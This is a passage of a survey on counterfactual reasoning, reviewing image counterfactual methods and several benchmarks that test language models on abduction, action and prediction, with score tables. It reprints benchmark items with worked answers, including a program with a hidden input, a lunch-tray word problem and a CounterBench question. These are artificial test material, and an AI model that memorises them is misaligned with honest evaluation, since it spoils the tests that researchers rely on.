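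Researchers who work with real medical images have to test counterfactuals indirectly. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) lacks the true mechanisms for its chest X-rays, so it uses a predictor that predicts a cause from its effects in the records. After changing the cause, it reads the effects from the new X-ray and checks whether the predictor returns the new value. This test rewards agreement with correlations in the records, which may have sources other than the causal link. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) evaluates its images using the formal properties, attribute predictors and realism, a strategy it describes as standard.

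### Digits with a known answer

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (Wu, McConnell and Iriondo, 2024) tests several methods on Morpho-MNIST by comparing their outputs directly with the true counterfactual images after random changes in thickness. The image error in the table is the average squared error per pixel, multiplied by 100, with brightness between 0 and 1.

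| Method | Image error | Thickness error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier diffusion model | 7.72 | 0.70 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder from 2023 | 2.20 | 0.31 |
| New method without matching of latent states | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| New method in full | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The two middle rows have nearly the same thickness error, so they score about the same on effectiveness. But the hierarchical autoencoder's image error is more than three times as large as the other model's. It changed the stroke thickness by the right amount but lost more of the individual digit.

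The new method generates counterfactual images during training, and a second network scores how closely they resemble real images with the new attributes. The full version also encodes each counterfactual image and penalises differences between its latent state and the original's. Pearl's procedure assumes that the exogenous variables are the same in both worlds, and the penalty makes this assumption a training target. The penalty also discourages latent states that contain the old thickness, because they would differ between the two images. Without it, training eventually became unstable, and large changes in brightness produced nonsensical digits.

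A method can pass a test with a known answer without recovering the latent state. Wu and Li simulate two variables with a common cause, both at about −8, and set the first to 3. The second should stay at −8.27. A method that didn't use the causal diagram moved it to 2.20, while theirs gave −8.26. But the first variable doesn't affect the second, so anyone with the diagram could have copied the old value.

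## Which step language models get wrong

People now ask language models counterfactual questions, which the models have to answer by carrying out abduction, action and prediction in words. This differs from asking what a model would have written under another prompt, where the hidden variables are the model's own random numbers. A wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed. One way to find out is to ask each question twice, once with the values of the hidden variables and once without. The first version needs no abduction, so the difference between the scores indicates how much trouble abduction causes.

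### A program with a hidden input

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, built such pairs of questions from short computer programs. Each program has a known input x and at least one hidden input r, which plays the part of the exogenous variable. The model sees the code, a value of x and the resulting output. It then has to work out what the output could have been with a different x and the same r. This is one of their programs, with shorter variable names:

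```
def f(x, r):
    a, b, i = 0, 0, 0
    while i < x:
        a += r + i
        b += 2 * i
        if a > b:
            a -= 5
        i += 1
    return (a + b) // 5
```

The program runs its loop x times. Each round adds to two running totals, a and b, and subtracts 5 from a if a is larger than b. At the end, the program adds the two totals together, divides the sum by 5 and rounds down. With x = 10, the output was 36. What could the output have been with x = 8?

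1. Abduction: with x = 10, the program returns 35 for r = 8, 36 for r = 9 and 37 for r = 10. No other whole number gives 36, so r = 9.
2. Action: replace x = 10 with x = 8.
3. Prediction: run the program with x = 8 and r = 9. The totals are 60 and 56, so the output is 116 / 5 rounded down, or 23.

If the output had been 35, both r = 7 and r = 8 would fit, and the correct answer would be the pair 22 and 21. The test therefore requires every possible output. The exact match score counts an answer only if it contains the whole set, while the F1 score gives partial credit. A model that listed only 21 would get 0 for exact match and 0.67 for F1.

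When several values of r fit, the model has to run the program once for each of them, but it needs only one run in the version that states r. Part of any gap between the scores may therefore come from this extra prediction rather than from abduction.

### Scores with and without abduction

Vashishtha and colleagues also wrote arithmetic word problems with a hidden amount. In one, Ravi orders lunch trays at $68 each, less a 14 per cent discount, plus an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the task is to find what 11 would have cost. Six discounted trays come to $350.88, so the fee is $0.50 per tray, and 11 trays would have cost $643.28 + $5.50 = $648.78. The table gives the percentage of such problems that each model solved.

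| Model | Hidden amount stated | Hidden amount concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 88.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 79.7 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 95.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 75.3 | 60.7 |

Every model did worse when it had to infer the amount. In Ravi's problem the inference takes only a few lines of arithmetic, yet GPT-4o's score across the set fell by 25 points. Among the Qwen models, the score with the amount concealed rose with model size, from 9 to 73 per cent.

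The programs were harder. When the question stated r, reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, were nearly perfect, and the other models solved over 70 per cent of the programs with while loops. The next table gives exact-match percentages when r was hidden.

| Model | If-else | Longer if-else | Three hidden inputs | While loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 17.2 | 29.9 | 34.8 | 6.2 |
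| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 22.0 | 28.7 | 36.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 54.9 | 73.0 | 41.3 | 58.5 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that models typically struggle with abduction, and that scaling up to 72 billion parameters doesn't fix the problem. The table supports this for models that answer without long reasoning, but less so for the models in the last three rows. Their claim that reasoning models get less than half of these questions right is true only for the programs with three hidden inputs, where a single output can leave many combinations of inputs to search. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since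 replaced them.

### Reading the models' reasoning

To locate the errors more directly, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate each model's written reasoning from 1 to 5 for planning and execution. The planning score measured whether the model first worked back to r and then forward to the new output, and the execution score measured whether its calculations were correct. Larger Qwen models scored higher on execution but not on planning, where the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter one on three of the four sets of programs.

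The typical failures were trying every value of r, assuming an arbitrary value, and splitting the problem into needless cases. Assuming a value skips abduction, but trying every value is a legitimate way to perform it, and is how we solved the program above. The rating instructions give the lowest planning score to an answer that starts by trying every value, even if it finds the right r. The planning scores therefore partly measure style, and the gap between stated and concealed values is better evidence that abduction is the weak step.

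### Can training fix it?

Vashishtha and colleagues trained small Qwen models on the simple if-else programs in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, which a stronger reasoning model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the problems itself and gets a reward when its final answer is exactly right. The table shows exact-match percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model.

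| Training | If-else | Longer if-else | Three hidden inputs | While loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning also improved the models' performance on word problems, which they had not practised, while supervised fine-tuning did not. The exception was the smallest model, which learned the if-else programs better through supervised fine-tuning (44 per cent against 20 with reinforcement learning). Planning scores were highest after reinforcement learning, but execution was poor on the programs with three hidden inputs and while loops, so many of the remaining errors were mistakes in calculation.

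Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result with probabilities in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. They gave Qwen models complete SCMs with ten yes-or-no variables and required answers to within 0.01. Some questions gave an observation and needed only abduction, others gave an intervention and needed only prediction, and counterfactual questions needed both. For models of 7 billion parameters or more, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on the observation and intervention questions, but it did not do so on counterfactuals at any size. In the answers they read, no model tried to infer the exogenous variables or build a twin network, before or after training. Explaining the twin network in the prompt made little difference.

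Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does right some of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 14 per cent of the if-else programs before training, so it had successes to build on. Models had fewer with Lu and colleagues' counterfactuals, because one question can involve up to 30 relevant variables and requires a sum over their values instead of a short list. The supervised methods also differed, because Lu and colleagues trained their models to give the answer without reasoning.

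High scores after training don't always mean a model has learned abduction. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, used reinforcement learning to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on causal calculations to 93.5 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning reached 70.2 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4 per cent. Their questions state the probabilities, so the model only has to choose a formula and put the numbers in. On the probability of necessity, accuracy rose from 1 to 79 per cent after a brief first round of training, which suggests the model had mainly lacked the formula.

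### What a small transformer has to compute

Abduction is much easier to learn when the equation can be inverted. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch on a single task. Each sequence contains pairs of numbers generated by y = βx + u, where β is the same throughout the sequence and u differs from pair to pair. The sequence ends with a pointer to one pair, (x_z, y_z), and a new value x*. The network has to predict what y would have been for that pair if x had been x*:

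y* = y_z + β(x* − x_z)

Nobody tells the network β, so it has to estimate it from all the pairs and then look up the right one.

With enough pairs, the transformer's error was close to the minimum possible. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a sequence. A network without it did no better than always guessing the average, because its last position received no information from the earlier pairs. Spreading eight attention heads over more layers and using more varied training data also reduced the error.

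The formula is another form of the earlier shortcut for linear models. If β = 2 and the pointer selects the pair (1, 3), a network can predict y at x = 4 as 3 + 2 × (4 − 1) = 9, without working out that u = 1. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that the network represents the noise u. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo prove that the same kind of shortcut exists whenever we can solve the equation for u, and their networks also learned several nonlinear examples. These results don't cover the case that makes the programs hard, where several hidden values fit the observations.

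### Other stages, another verdict

Which step looks hardest also depends on how a study divides the task. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, first published in May 2025 and later updated with GPT-5, used four stages:

1. Identify the cause, the outcome, the background factors and the intermediate variables.
2. Draw the causal diagram.
3. Identify what the antecedent changes.
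4. Work out the new values of the intermediate variables and the outcome.

The researchers tested models on 11 datasets of text, images, mathematics and code, and supplied the correct results of the earlier stages each time. Models drew the diagrams well, mostly with F1 scores above 0.9, and usually identified the change. They did worse on the first and last stages, and GPT-5's scores for the counterfactual outcome ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. These results suggest that prediction is harder for models than action.

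But no stage involves inferring a hidden variable. In one of their examples, a low-income student without tutoring studies 5 hours a week and scores 78. With tutoring, she would have studied 9 hours and scored 85. The formula calculates her score from tutoring, study time and income alone. A classmate with the same income who scored 95 without tutoring would also get 85 with it, because the formula has no term for whatever made the classmate do better. Another dataset asks for sums in base nine instead of base ten, so that 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that these sums have no hidden variable to infer. Neither test requires abduction, so the results can't show that it is the hardest step.

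### Tests from 2026

Most tests of newer models don't separate Pearl's three steps. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) compares running programs forwards with reasoning backwards about them, and backwards was not always harder. On the simplest programs, GPT-5 Mini scored 90 per cent forwards and 81 backwards. On the most complex ones, it scored 36 per cent forwards and 83 backwards, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60 and 92.

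In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.6 Sol in October 2026. On yes-or-no counterfactuals from CLadder, a widely used generator of causal questions, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 94 and 93 per cent right with reasoning, and 70 and 72 per cent without it. Clarke and colleagues warn that models can do well on CLadder by exploiting patterns in the wording and numbers. A simple classifier that used only such patterns got 87 per cent right overall but 49 per cent on these counterfactuals, so the patterns don't explain the models' success there. The models may still have seen CLadder questions in training, because the generator has been public since 2023.

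The same models scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on a similar test called CounterBench. *FLEx* (2026) reproduces one of its questions, in which Blorn causes Fizo, either of them causes Plim, and Plim leads through two more steps to Jext. Blorn occurs with probability 0.4, and we observe Plim. Would Jext occur if Fizo had not occurred?

This question needs abduction, although Vashishtha and colleagues list CounterBench among the tests that don't. Without the observation, the probability of Jext would be 0.4. Since Fizo occurs only if Blorn does, Plim shows that Blorn occurred. Blorn would have caused Plim without Fizo, so the answer is yes.

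This inference is correct in the wrong answer printed beside the question. The next claim is that Blorn would have caused Fizo anyway, which amounts to leaving Fizo's equation in place, so the error is in the action step. The final answer is "no", even though the explanation includes the conclusion that Jext would still occur.

Every GPT model tested on CounterBench, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48 and 53 per cent, with or without reasoning. One such mistake doesn't explain this, because models of such different ability should not score about the same on puzzles this short. Part of the cause may be the prompt, which asked for a one-word answer, or errors in the test's answer key.

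Two other tests from 2026 measure counterfactual reasoning as a whole. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 65 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) asked models to label counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92 per cent of the time and recognised only 20 per cent of the invalid claims, compared with 75 per cent for the older GPT-4 Turbo. "It depends" is the right answer when the evidence leaves a counterfactual open, as Bob's record did, but a model that gives this answer almost every time has not checked whether the evidence supports it.
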